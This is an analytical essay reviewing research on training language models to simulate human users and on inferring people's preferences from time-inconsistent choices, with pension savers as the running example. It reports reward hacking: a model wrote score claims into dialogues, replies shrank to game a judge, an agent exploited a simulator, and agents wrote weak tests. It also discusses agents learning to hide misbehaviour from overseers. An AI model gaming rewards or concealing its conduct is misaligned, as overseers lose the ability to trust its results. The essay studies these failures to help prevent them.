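Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) objected in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* that both signals tie the model to one reply, when the same person could have said many other things. Their method, Turing-RL, uses the third signal, which is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person.

They used two sets of data. One contained chats between people and AI assistants, with 1,288 users, and the other contained discussions on the forum Reddit, with 1,282. For each user, the model saw some earlier messages and a short description of the person that another model had written from them. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on real replies with invented reasoning. They then had it write four replies at a time, and a much larger Qwen model compared each with the real reply. If the judge's score was s, the reward was

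(min(s, 5) − 1)/6

A score of 4 means the judge can't tell which reply is real. The cap at 5 removes any benefit from scoring above that. A reply that looks far more human than the real one has probably exploited a weakness of the judge, and Wang and colleagues had seen this in early experiments. They also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real ones.

In a test of the result, 360 people saw a user's history and two replies, one by the user and one by the model, and picked the one they thought the user had written. The table shows how often they picked the model's reply.

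| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 49% | 41% |
| Supervised, then similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Supervised, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The margins of error are about 5 or 6 points. On Reddit, both rewards did better than supervised training, with no clear difference between them. On chat, Turing-RL did significantly better than either alternative.

However, if a simulator's replies had the same distribution as a user's real ones, judges could only guess, and would pick the simulator's half the time. So 57% is not obviously better than 50%, and the two alternatives were closer to 50% on chat. Judges who prefer the model's reply to the real one may be responding to something that seems typical of the user, which the cap was supposed to discourage.

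A judge that looks at one reply at a time also can't detect that a model never makes the less common choice. In the 60/40 example, suppose the judge gives a 4 when the model and the person choose alike, a 6 when only the model makes the common choice, and a 2 when only the person does. With the cap, a model that always makes the common choice averages 0.57, while one that matches the proportions averages 0.46. The judge could correct this if the person's history showed how patient they were, or if the judge compared a large batch of the model's choices with a large batch of real ones.

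Wang and colleagues found that the probability reward did worse than the other two, which conflicts with Gandhi and colleagues' ranking. The comparison is not quite fair to the probability reward. Gandhi and colleagues trained the reasoning while raising the probability of the real reply given that reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained only the reasoning, because training was more stable that way. They also left the model trained with this reward out of their test with people, because a language model had already rated it lower. Their judge for the similarity reward was far larger than the one that Gandhi and colleagues' model had fooled.

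One of their smaller results is relevant to choices. When the model got only the short description of a user, without the earlier messages, a judge found its replies about as human, but they were less similar to what the user had actually said. A description evidently captures much of a person's style but not what the person will say.

### Shoppers who leave

Shopping is closer to a choice experiment, because a customer's next action is on record. *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 52,137 sessions from a large online shop. At each step, the model received the pages the customer had visited and predicted whether the customer would click, type or leave. It also had to name the button or write the search text.

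Researchers first fine-tuned the model on real actions paired with reasons that another model had generated, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 0.5 for a readable format and a small bonus for confident reasoning, measured by how far its word probabilities were from uniform. The remaining rewards depended on the action.

| Real action | Reward for the right type | Reward for filling in the details | Reward for matching the real text |
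|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.3 | – | – |
| Click | 0.3 | 0.2 | up to 1,000 |
| Type and submit | 0.3 | 0.2 | up to 1,000.1 |

The factor of 1,000 is there because leaving is the easiest action to predict exactly. With a simple reward for correct actions, a model can score well by predicting that the customer leaves.

The 3-billion-parameter model predicted 27.7% of actions exactly, compared with 16.8% after supervised training and 0.3% before any training. The results for the separate actions imply that about 27% of the test actions were departures, so a program that always predicted "leave" would have come close to 27.7%.

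The model also improved on clicks, where its exact accuracy rose from 4.9% to 7.4%, and on typing, where it rose from 3.8% to 7.5%. But about four fifths of the overall gain came from departures, where accuracy rose from 50% to 82%. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, also scored 27.7%, getting 97% of departures right and hardly anything else.

Zhang and colleagues write that their goal is to learn the tendencies of real customers, not to predict a single correct action. Exact accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has learned those tendencies. It's also unclear whether the bonus for confidence helps. Without it, exact accuracy fell by 0.8 points, but the model identified the type of action slightly better.

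Simulated savers could go wrong in the same way. If people withdraw pension money in 9% of months, a model that never withdraws matches them in 91% of months.

### ODYSSIM and its reward hacking

In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a much broader attempt to train a model of human behaviour. They started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as it was before it was trained as an assistant, because that training makes models agreeable and similar to one another.

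The researchers first trained the model on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources. Where a source did not describe the speaker, another model wrote a description from only the first 60% of the conversation, so that the description couldn't give away the ending. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each of 23 tests, including conversation, role-play and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Finally, they had the experts write many answers, used the rewards to select the best, and fine-tuned the model from the first stage on about 59,000 of these.

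The average score over the 23 tests rose from 26.9 to 41.1 after the first stage and to 64.6 at the end. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored about 65. The small model was best or tied for best on eight tests, more than any of those three. Its results may partly reflect the training setup, because the same model assigned the rewards and judged replies in the final tests.

A test on unfamiliar tasks is more convincing. The model played customers in 165 retail and airline tasks, and its reactions to the agent scored 93.2 for agreement with people's reactions, compared with 93.5 for real people.

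The model gained the most in conversation and social skill. It gained little on SocSci210, a test built from people's answers in social-science studies, where it scored 75.1, compared with 73.6 for the ordinary Qwen3-8B assistant and 78.0 for Gemini. This test resembles a questionnaire about money more than a chat does.

Zhou and colleagues also describe how their models cheated. In a simulated social situation called Sotopia, a judge rated several things, including how the characters' relationship developed. The model began inserting remarks about the rating into the dialogue, for example that the relationship score should be perfect. At one point this happened in 20% to 25% of conversations. The researchers used another language model to detect these remarks and penalised them, after which the rate fell to almost zero. Training against a detector can also teach a model to cheat in ways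 the detector misses, so a low rate is weaker evidence that the model isn't cheating after such training than before it.

In two other tests, the judge subtracted points for every mistake. Short replies contain few claims that could be wrong, and in one of the tests the model's answers shrank to "I'm okay" or "I'm fine". The rewards were rising, but the researchers noticed the problem because they were also tracking the length of the replies. They switched to a judge with a list of positive criteria, and in that test they also rewarded the model for matching the length and words of the real reply.

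### When another agent exploits the simulation

Errors in a simulated person can also spread to assistants. Developers have assistants practise on simulated users during training, and reinforcement learning rewards an assistant for whatever works on those users.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, showed this with customer-service agents that learned by talking to a customer simulated by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. One agent trained with a customer whose wording was almost fixed, and another with a customer whose wording varied much more. The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards sooner. Its results also held up when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the test.

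When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, the same agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the varied customer held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the first. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the first agent had learned to exploit DeepSeek's habits, perhaps by phrasing questions to get extra hints. They don't identify exactly how it did this, but a general failure of training wouldn't easily explain why the score fell with one customer and not the other.

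An assistant that advises savers could learn a similar trick. Some small models nearly always choose whichever payment comes first in the question. An assistant trained with these models as simulated savers would learn to list the pension first, because that makes them choose it. Its success rate would be high in training but would drop with real people.

Varying the wording would not fix this, because the preference for the first option doesn't depend on wording. Making the simulated user less able does not always help either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compares agents trained with strong and weak simulated users. On one benchmark, the performance of small agents trained with weak users dropped less when they were paired with weak users instead of strong ones, but only because they had done worse with strong users.

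Better simulators seem to help. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter user simulator trained on human conversations and then rewarded for showing 13 realistic habits at suitable moments. With each of the nine unfamiliar user models in the test, agents that had practised on this simulator did better than agents that had practised on GPT-5.5. The user models were also programs, so they may share some of the simulator's errors. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites two earlier results that show how much the simulation matters. In a cooking game, an agent trained with an imitation of human players went on to cooperate with real ones. But language models trained to please simulated users can learn to manipulate and deceive them.

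### A reward for human patience

The studies above reward models for resembling people in chats, forum posts, shopping, surveys, customer service and gambles. No published work appears to reward a language model for matching people's choices between sooner and later payments. The closest work, *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), edits a model's activations to shift its advice on whether to take money now or later, much as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did. The method can make the advice more or less patient, but it uses no human data to set how patient the advice should be.

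Training a model to sound like a person is a poor substitute for training it to weigh present and future rewards as people do. The model could write "I really need the cash right now" exactly as a real participant would, but write it just as often when the later payment is ten times larger.

The reward from the gambling study would be easy to adapt. The model would read two dated payments, reason, and write the probability q that a particular person takes the sooner one. The reward could be

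R = 1 − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the person took the sooner payment and 0 if not. When 60% of people take it, the average reward is 0.76 at q = 0.6 and 0.60 at q = 1, so honest probabilities win. Unlike the logarithm, this reward never becomes infinitely negative after a confident mistake, which makes training easier to keep stable.

If the model answers without reasoning first, supervised fine-tuning like that used for Centaur is enough. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra effort if the reasoning is useful, or if the target can be measured only over a whole simulation, such as how often savers break their plans.

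Matching the percentage of people who choose each payment doesn't determine how many reverse their preferences. Suppose 60% of people take the sooner payment when it is available today, and 40% take it when both payments are delayed by a year. Anywhere from 20% to 60% of people could have chosen to wait in the delayed case but taken the sooner payment when it was available today. A model that answered the two questions independently would produce this reversal 36% of the time and the opposite one 16% of the time. The training data must therefore include both answers from the same people, and the model must have its first answer as input when it gives the second. To capture a real change of mind, the second answer has to come from a later day.

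The questions also have to vary the delay and the increase separately, because on Kirby's questionnaire a model could earn a high reward by responding only to the increase. Wording the delays consistently also helps. The study of Qwen3's advice gave delays in days where possible, since "a year" may have different associations from "365 days".

The first check after training would use new sums and delays. The share of people who wait should rise with the premium and fall with the delay, a pattern that most of the open models tested by Tak and colleagues did not show. Swapping the order of the options should change little. The fitted k should stay about the same when the wording changes, and its spread across simulated people should match the spread among real people. None of these measures should be part of the reward. Reply length was a useful warning sign in *ODYSSIM* because the reward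 did not yet depend on it.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) sets a standard for predicting an individual's choices. It uses data from 100 people who each made about 141 choices between payments at different dates. A simple model of decision-making, fitted separately to each person, mispredicted 7.5% of choices it had not seen, and 6.3% when it was also fitted to how long the person took to decide. If a language model sees the same earlier choices and makes many more errors, it has not learned how that person weighs delays, even if its replies sound human.

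The hardest test is to introduce a change that was absent from the training data. For example, a designer could tell both real and simulated participants that a bank guarantees the later payment, then compare how much more often each group waits than without the guarantee.

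## What an agent can learn about people's interests from inconsistent choices

A simulated saver should withdraw pension money when a real saver would. An assistant that manages a real saver's pension should instead act in the saver's interest, and the saver may later regret a withdrawal. The assistant must therefore work out what the saver wants, and past choices are usually the most plentiful evidence. If those choices conflict, it needs a way to decide which to rely on.

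### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued in 2000 that this could help scientists model how people and animals learn, and could supply a reward function for training a capable agent. Skalse and Abate point out that some uses demand more accuracy than others. An agent meant to serve a person needs the correct reward function, while any reward function that produces the right behaviour is enough if the agent only has to copy them.

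The inference requires an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions. The most common one is noisy rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to

e^(αQ)

where Q is the action's value to the person and a larger α means fewer mistakes. An algorithm then searches for the rewards that make the observed actions most probable.

Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, so it implies that people most often do what they value most. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. If this person accepts a cigarette on 90% of occasions, the algorithm with α = 1 infers that smoking is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to them than abstaining. This estimate predicts their behaviour well, but an assistant that relied on it would keep supplying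 them with cigarettes. Watching them for longer would only increase the algorithm's confidence in this wrong estimate.

### Doughnuts on the way to a café

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that allows for systematic mistakes. It assumes that people may discount hyperbolically, so that an action with utility U, taken d steps from now, has the value

U/(1 + kd) + the expected value of the next action, d + 1 steps from now

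The program allows for both naive and sophisticated people, who differ in how they predict that next action.

In the researchers' scenarios, someone walks through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and eats at the café.

The same tastes can produce both walks. Suppose a doughnut gives 10 on arrival and −5 a step later, while a meal at the café gives 4 on arrival and 10 a step later. The shop is four steps away, the café is two steps beyond it, the detour adds two steps, and k = 1.

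| | Doughnut | Café, short route | Café, long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 1.17 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Value at the shop door | 7.5 | 3.83 | – |

A naive walker takes the short route to the café but changes their mind at the doughnut shop's door and gets a doughnut instead. A sophisticated walker foresees that the short route would end in a doughnut, worth 1.17, and takes the long route.

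The program uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and types of planner make Alice's observed steps likely. From her walk, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, because she set off towards it, but she can't value it much more, because she didn't walk past the doughnut shop.

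When the program also allows for false beliefs, more explanations fit the choices. Alice may not have known that another doughnut shop, closer to where she started, was open. Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

In the hardest test, the same person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A version that did not model time-inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could account for the café visit only as noise.

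The researchers compared these inferences with people's judgements. In one experiment, 120 people had seen two earlier trips to the café and knew that the walker was familiar with the neighbourhood. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without that background, and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program also ranked temptation lower in this case.

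After seeing the three outings, 54% of 50 people judged that the walker preferred the café. With a sample that size, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the result is consistent with both the program's 0.59 and an even split. Even close agreement with human judges would not prove that the inference was right, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

The result also depends on how the program defines a preference. It counts an option as preferred if its total utility is higher without discounting. In the example above, that is the café, with a total of 14 against 5. Alice would disagree when she is at the shop door, and nothing in her behaviour shows that she is wrong.

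### What a biased person can reveal

Biased choices can reveal more about a person's goals than perfect ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed this in *Human irrationality* with simulated people, because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true reward. They gave each simulated person a reward and a bias, such as short-sightedness or optimism, then gave the bias to a program and used it to infer the reward from the person's choices.

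In one experiment, a driver merging into traffic had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much speed mattered. A program that had learned nothing from the driving would give each reward a probability of 1/4, for an average log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the program's loss was 1.383, because the driver behaved much the same whatever the reward. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690, which corresponds to a typical probability of 50% for the true reward. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed revealed that preference by leaving the road to overtake.

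Alice's lapse was informative for a similar reason. If she had walked straight to the café, an agent couldn't have told whether she valued it slightly more than a doughnut or a hundred times more. Because she gave in at the door, the agent could narrow that range.

In small random environments, all but one of the biases made inference better than perfect rationality did, at some strength of the bias and with enough observations. The result for hyperbolic discounting is weak evidence about changes of mind, though, because the simulated people never reverse a preference. Chan and colleagues used a step-by-step formula under which a single reward V, n steps away, is worth V/(1 + nkV). This is a hyperbola, but adding the same wait to two rewards never changes their order. The simulated people also discount larger rewards more steeply, whereas real people tend to be more patient about larger sums.

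The program benefited from a bias only if its model of people included that bias. When it treated biased people as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had never observed them. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because the larger one is too far away for them to consider. A program that models them as having considered both will infer that the distant reward isn't worth much more. With four possible rewards, a program that makes no inference gives the true one a probability of 25%, for a log loss of 1.39. A program with the wrong model may give nearly all the probability to a false one and 1% to the true one, for a log loss of 4.6.

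An imperfect model of people's biases can still be useful. In many cases, a program that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A program that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low γ and a fixed planning horizon, also did better than that baseline. This is encouraging for a designer who knows that savers discount hyperbolically but doesn't know their k. It helps less if the designer can't tell whether savers are impatient, distrustful or bad at arithmetic, because those explanations differ in kind.

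People can also make mistakes because they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone gradually get better at pursuing a goal. It proves that the observer can reliably infer the goal under some assumptions about how the person learns, but that no such guarantee is possible under others.

### Behaviour alone does not separate goals from errors

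Each of these programs starts with a short list of possible biases. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could infer without one. They otherwise make the task as easy as possible by supposing that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They describe the person as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's mistakes, and the observer has to recover both.

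Every reward function fits a person's behaviour, given a suitable planner. A saver who withdraws pension money may want to spend it and be planning well, may want a secure old age and be giving in to temptation, or may want nothing and be acting by habit. Observing more situations can't rule any of these out, because a planner can include a different mistake for every situation.

An assistant that doesn't know which reward is correct can't rule out a large shortfall by acting cautiously. Whatever policy it follows, there is some possible reward under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any possible reward.

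When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. Saying that the person behaves this way but wants nothing requires hardly any more information, so this absurd explanation is among the simplest.

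A preference for simpler explanations also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. A person who pursues a goal with certain mistakes behaves identically to someone who has the opposite goal and systematically acts against it. For example, a saver might want a comfortable retirement, or might want poverty and keep failing to achieve it. These explanations are about equally simple because they differ by only two minus signs.

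The last step, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation must state how strong each human bias is in each situation, and that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. They also note that nobody has found a simple rule for extracting people's goals from their actions. These are good reasons, and the problem of opposite rewards doesn't depend on them. The results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation is the shortest.

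Nobody would seriously believe that someone who saves money wants to be poor. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people must judge one another using shared "normative assumptions" that they can't have learned from behaviour alone. Evans and colleagues' program contains one, because it considers only planners that try to get what they want.

### When the discount function is known

Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observations of a person's choices can leave an observer too uncertain about the person's reward to advise them well. This is true even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how noisy their choices are.

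Under noisy rationality, the probabilities of actions depend only on the differences between their values. If every action available to a person in a later situation becomes better by the same amount, their choices there stay the same. Reaching that situation becomes more attractive, but a lower reward for the step that leads there can cancel this out exactly. The size of the reduction needed depends on the discount function.

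A saver can spend money now for a reward of 10, or save it and receive a payout one step later. The saver discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the payout counts for half its value. Two explanations fit the saver's behaviour equally well.

| | Reward for saving now | Reward from the payout | Value of saving to this saver | Value of saving with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving is a sacrifice | −4 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
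| Saving is a pleasure | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The saver usually spends the money, because 10 is more than 6. An adviser who wants to recommend what a more patient person, with γ = 0.9, would do should recommend saving under the first explanation and spending under the second. The adviser can't tell from the saver's behaviour which explanation is correct.

Skalse and Abate prove two general versions of this for environments that always end within a limited number of steps. The first version applies to any two discount functions that differ at some delay short enough to matter. In at least one environment, whatever the true reward, another reward produces the same behaviour under the first function but different behaviour under the second. In the second version, the person's discounting is not exponential and the adviser's is, and the two rewards can even lead to different best plans.

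The second theorem covers nearly all such environments, but requires the discount functions to differ in the first step. The environment only has to contain some later situation that the person's choices can make more or less likely, which is true of almost any real decision.

A person with k = 0.013 per day values a reward one day away at 98.7% of its full value, and a reward one year away at 17%. An adviser could avoid the second theorem by using γ = 0.987 per day, but would then value the reward a year away at less than 1%. Although meant to correct impatience, the adviser would be more impatient than the person about distant rewards, and the first theorem would still apply.

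These theorems are a smaller problem in practice than they may seem, because the other reward they prove exists need not be believable. Few people both enjoy giving up money and care nothing about getting it back, so an adviser with some common sense could reject the second explanation in the table.

If the saver could decline the payout, and the adviser knew that declining was worth 0, the adviser could also learn how much the payout was worth from the saver's choice between accepting and declining. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2026 result of this kind by van der Laan and colleagues, which shows that an observer can identify the reward exactly if, for every situation, they know a way of acting whose average reward is zero. But the observer has to know this from something other than the person's choices.

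### Evidence other than choices

An agent could look at how a person reaches a decision, since the same action can serve opposite goals. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong hand at poker, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice stays in the game. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is even better.

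If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read its code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. The observer would need to know what each part of the code stands for, which is much harder to establish for parts of a human brain.

A simpler option is to ask people what they want. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, compare stated preferences with observed behaviour and with measures of well-being, such as surveys of how often people feel good. All three have weaknesses. People's stated preferences change when a question describes the same risk as a possible loss instead of a possible gain. Well-being surveys don't assume that people choose what is good for them, but general happiness may have little to do with the decision at hand. Benthall and Shekman recommend combining several sources.

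They also recommend against letting a system keep learning people's interests while it is in use, because it could influence the evidence it learns from. For example, a system that advises savers could persuade them to want less, which would make them easier to satisfy.

People may reveal more about their interests when they deliberately teach an assistant what to do than when they go about their lives. A smoker might never go a day without cigarettes, but could easily tell an assistant to stop ordering them. The assistant still needs a reason to give this instruction more weight than the smoker's request for cigarettes the next morning.

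### The planning self and the choosing self

If a saver plans in January to leave the pension alone and asks to withdraw money in June, whose instructions should an assistant follow?

One reason to favor the January plan is that the saver could compare the options then without being tempted by either. The saver may also have tried to make the plan binding, which is evidence that they expected to change their mind and wanted to follow the plan anyway. In retirement, they may well wish they had kept to it.

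Later regret about not saving is weaker evidence of a person's interests than it seems. When someone looks back, the effort of saving would already be over and only its benefits would remain, so they have as much reason to be biased as someone giving in to temptation.

One reason to follow the saver's choice in June is that they may know something they didn't know in January. The rent may be due, or they may have lost a job. An assistant that treated every change of mind as a lapse would refuse to help when the saver needed it most. Another reason is that the saver has to go without the money in June, whereas making the plan in January required no sacrifice.

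It is also unclear which of a person's earlier preferences an assistant should follow. A hyperbolic discounter's priorities shift slightly with distance from a choice, and she never weighs all dates equally. Even at the start of her walk, Alice valued the café at 1.82 and the doughnut at 1.17. An assistant that used the undiscounted totals of 14 and 5 would be applying a standard that Alice never used.

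Siding with the planning self can also give an assistant a lot of power. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if people are not fully rational, an agent that maximises the reward they are assumed to have can gain by overriding their behaviour. They point out that, in this sense, the robot that served people's preferences best would take control away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the main problem with their mathematics is that it has no term for a person's right to make their own decisions.

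If the saver asked in advance for help in resisting temptation, and nothing relevant has changed since, the assistant has more reason to follow the January plan than the June choice. Without such a request, it has only its own theory that the June choice is a mistake, and the models above show how easily such a theory can be wrong. It would then be safer to remind the saver of the plan, or suggest waiting a day, than to refuse to carry out the June choice.

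### When longer visits make people worse off

Online platforms already face this problem on a large scale. Most infer what people want from what they click on and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

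Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. The thoughtful self decides whether to visit the platform, and gets an average benefit of v from each post or video while still interested. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. Time spent elsewhere is worth W per item. With probability p, an item tempts the impulsive self into looking at one more, whether or not the thoughtful self wants to leave. The user's average net benefit and length of visit are

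net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The thoughtful self foresees the wasted time and stays away if the net benefit would be negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, it wants to see five items on average.

| Temptation to continue, p | Average length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

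Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the setting that produces the longest visits gives the user no net benefit. If the platform moves p past that setting, the user abruptly quits, after a period in which every change seemed to work.

Now suppose the platform makes its content more interesting, raising q to 0.9 and leaving p at 0. Visits again last ten items on average, but the net benefit is 10 instead of 0. The platform can't distinguish these cases from the length of visits alone. In the model, the platform wants to make users happy, so it can get this wrong without being greedy.

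Eliminating temptation isn't always best either, because tempting content may also be more valuable. If v rises from 2 to 2.4 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, the net benefit increases from 5 to 6. Minimising the time users regret would also be a poor goal, because a platform could achieve it by having no users.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out more about whether users are interested or only hooked. It could ask users after a visit how worthwhile it was, and check whether longer visits get better answers. It could measure how many people come back as well as how long they stay. It could also insert breaks, since someone who was only hooked is more likely to leave at a break than someone who is still interested.

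In the model, only the thoughtful self's preferences count toward the user's net benefit. If the impulsive self got pleasure worth 0.6 from each of the five extra items in a ten-item visit, counting that pleasure would raise the net benefit from 0 to 3. The researchers say they treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the real ones, but their equations don't justify this choice.

### An adviser with a duty of loyalty

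Fiduciaries, such as trustees and doctors, have long had a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards clients who know less than they do. Benthall and Shekman propose a procedure for designing AI systems that meet this duty. A designer first identifies the setting and the people the system serves, then works out their interests, and only then trains the system to promote those interests.

They distinguish an obedience model of loyalty, in which a fiduciary follows the client's instructions, from a best-interests model, in which it uses its own judgement on the client's behalf. They prefer the second because people can't give complete instructions to a complex system, and the system's design may manipulate the instructions they do give. A modest example of the best-interests model is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while in case someone deleted them by accident.

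Legal standards can supply some of the normative assumptions that behaviour can't. Under the prudent investor rule, trustees must invest according to accepted financial theory, so they don't have to infer each client's goals from their spending. Benthall and Shekman imagine a similar "prudent user rule" for a social media company whose service turns out to be addictive. A court that applied this rule could find the company negligent for treating time spent on the service as a measure of users' interests. But such rules also let designers ignore real differences between people.

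They also suggest that a fiduciary could correct a client's impatience by learning the client's reward function under one assumed level of patience, then basing its advice on the same reward function with more patience. Skalse and Abate show that reusing a learned reward function in this way is unreliable. In the earlier table, such an adviser might tell the saver to save or to spend, depending on which of two equally well-fitting reward functions it had learned. The proposal could still work if the adviser also asked the saver what the payout was for.

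### Choosing a horizon for other reasons

An agent that doesn't have to resemble anyone can have whatever time horizon suits its task. A long horizon can help agents share a resource. In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents play Common Harvest, a game in which players destroy a shared supply if they take too much too early.

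The researchers gave some agents five statements from a psychological questionnaire, such as one about being willing to give up immediate happiness for future outcomes. Other agents got seven statements about living for the present. In a second method, they edited the model's activations and could adjust the strength of the effect. Neither method required further training.

Agents given the long-term statements made the resource last longer, and groups with more of these agents earned more in total. This is hard to attribute to patience alone, because agents given the short-term statements were also told to value their own convenience and ignore warnings. Either instruction could lead an agent to over-harvest even if it didn't discount the future.

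A short horizon can make an agent safer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured reward through a series of actions its designers didn't want. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a point if the program passes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the point also reinforces how the agent wrote the tests, so it learns to write tests that any program would pass.

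MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each step only on that step's immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be later. An agent that writes tests gets no credit for that step when its code later passes them, so it gains from writing weak tests only if the overseer approves of them. In effect γ is 0, and any foresight comes from the overseer. The researchers built test environments involving programming, loan applications and a simple grid world, and conclude that the method can reduce this kind of reward hacking. However, the agent can't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer fails to see the value of its early steps.

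A pension adviser trained with MONA could still recommend saving for forty years, provided the overseer approved of the advice when the agent gave it.

### Rewards modelled on social instincts

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the choice of reward function deserves its own research field. Byrnes points out that reversing the reward in a game-playing program makes it an expert at losing instead of winning. Yet textbooks on reinforcement learning spend a few paragraphs on choosing rewards and hundreds of pages on maximising them.

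A reward function can penalise only the lies it detects, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. In a companion essay, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that any reward based only on visible behaviour will eventually teach a capable agent to misbehave in secret.

Byrnes sees human social instincts as evidence that other kinds of reward are possible. People often feel compassion or pride when nobody is watching. According to Byrnes, this is because the brain's rewards also respond to thoughts. For example, someone may feel pleasure on realising that a remark from an hour ago was a compliment. If the brain penalised only the sight of a spider, people would learn to avoid the penalty by closing their eyes.

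Addiction shows that people's goals can conflict with what they find rewarding. Many people avoid an addictive drug even though taking it would be rewarding, and some people with an alcohol problem take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Most of us would approve of this because it helps people act on their plans rather than their urges. But as Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design*, a programmer would be alarmed if an AI system altered its own reward in the same way, because its eventual goals would be much harder to predict.

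Byrnes contrasted the ease with which people learn to drive with the cost of teaching a machine. One reader replied that the difference came more from people's prior experience, and from roads built for human drivers, than from people's reward functions. Another asked whether the brain uses reinforcement learning at all, and Byrnes accepts that neuroscientists disagree about this. Byrnes expects the most dangerous systems to differ from today's language models, but a third reader thought that the argument applies to language models too, because reinforcement learning plays a growing part in their training.

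Another exchange, in the comments on *Reward Function Design*, was about whether designers should start by specifying what they want an agent to care about. Byrnes answered that someone who could specify this perfectly in code would hardly need reinforcement learning, because they could build the goal directly into the agent's planner.

There are also reasons to doubt human instincts as a model. One of Byrnes's examples of pride is mocking a stranger's jeans to please one's friends. An AI system rewarded based on its thoughts could also learn to disguise them, just as one rewarded based on its behaviour can learn to hide what it does. And copying these instincts would not tell a pension adviser whether to follow the January plan or the June request, since people who have them are inconsistent about such choices themselves.
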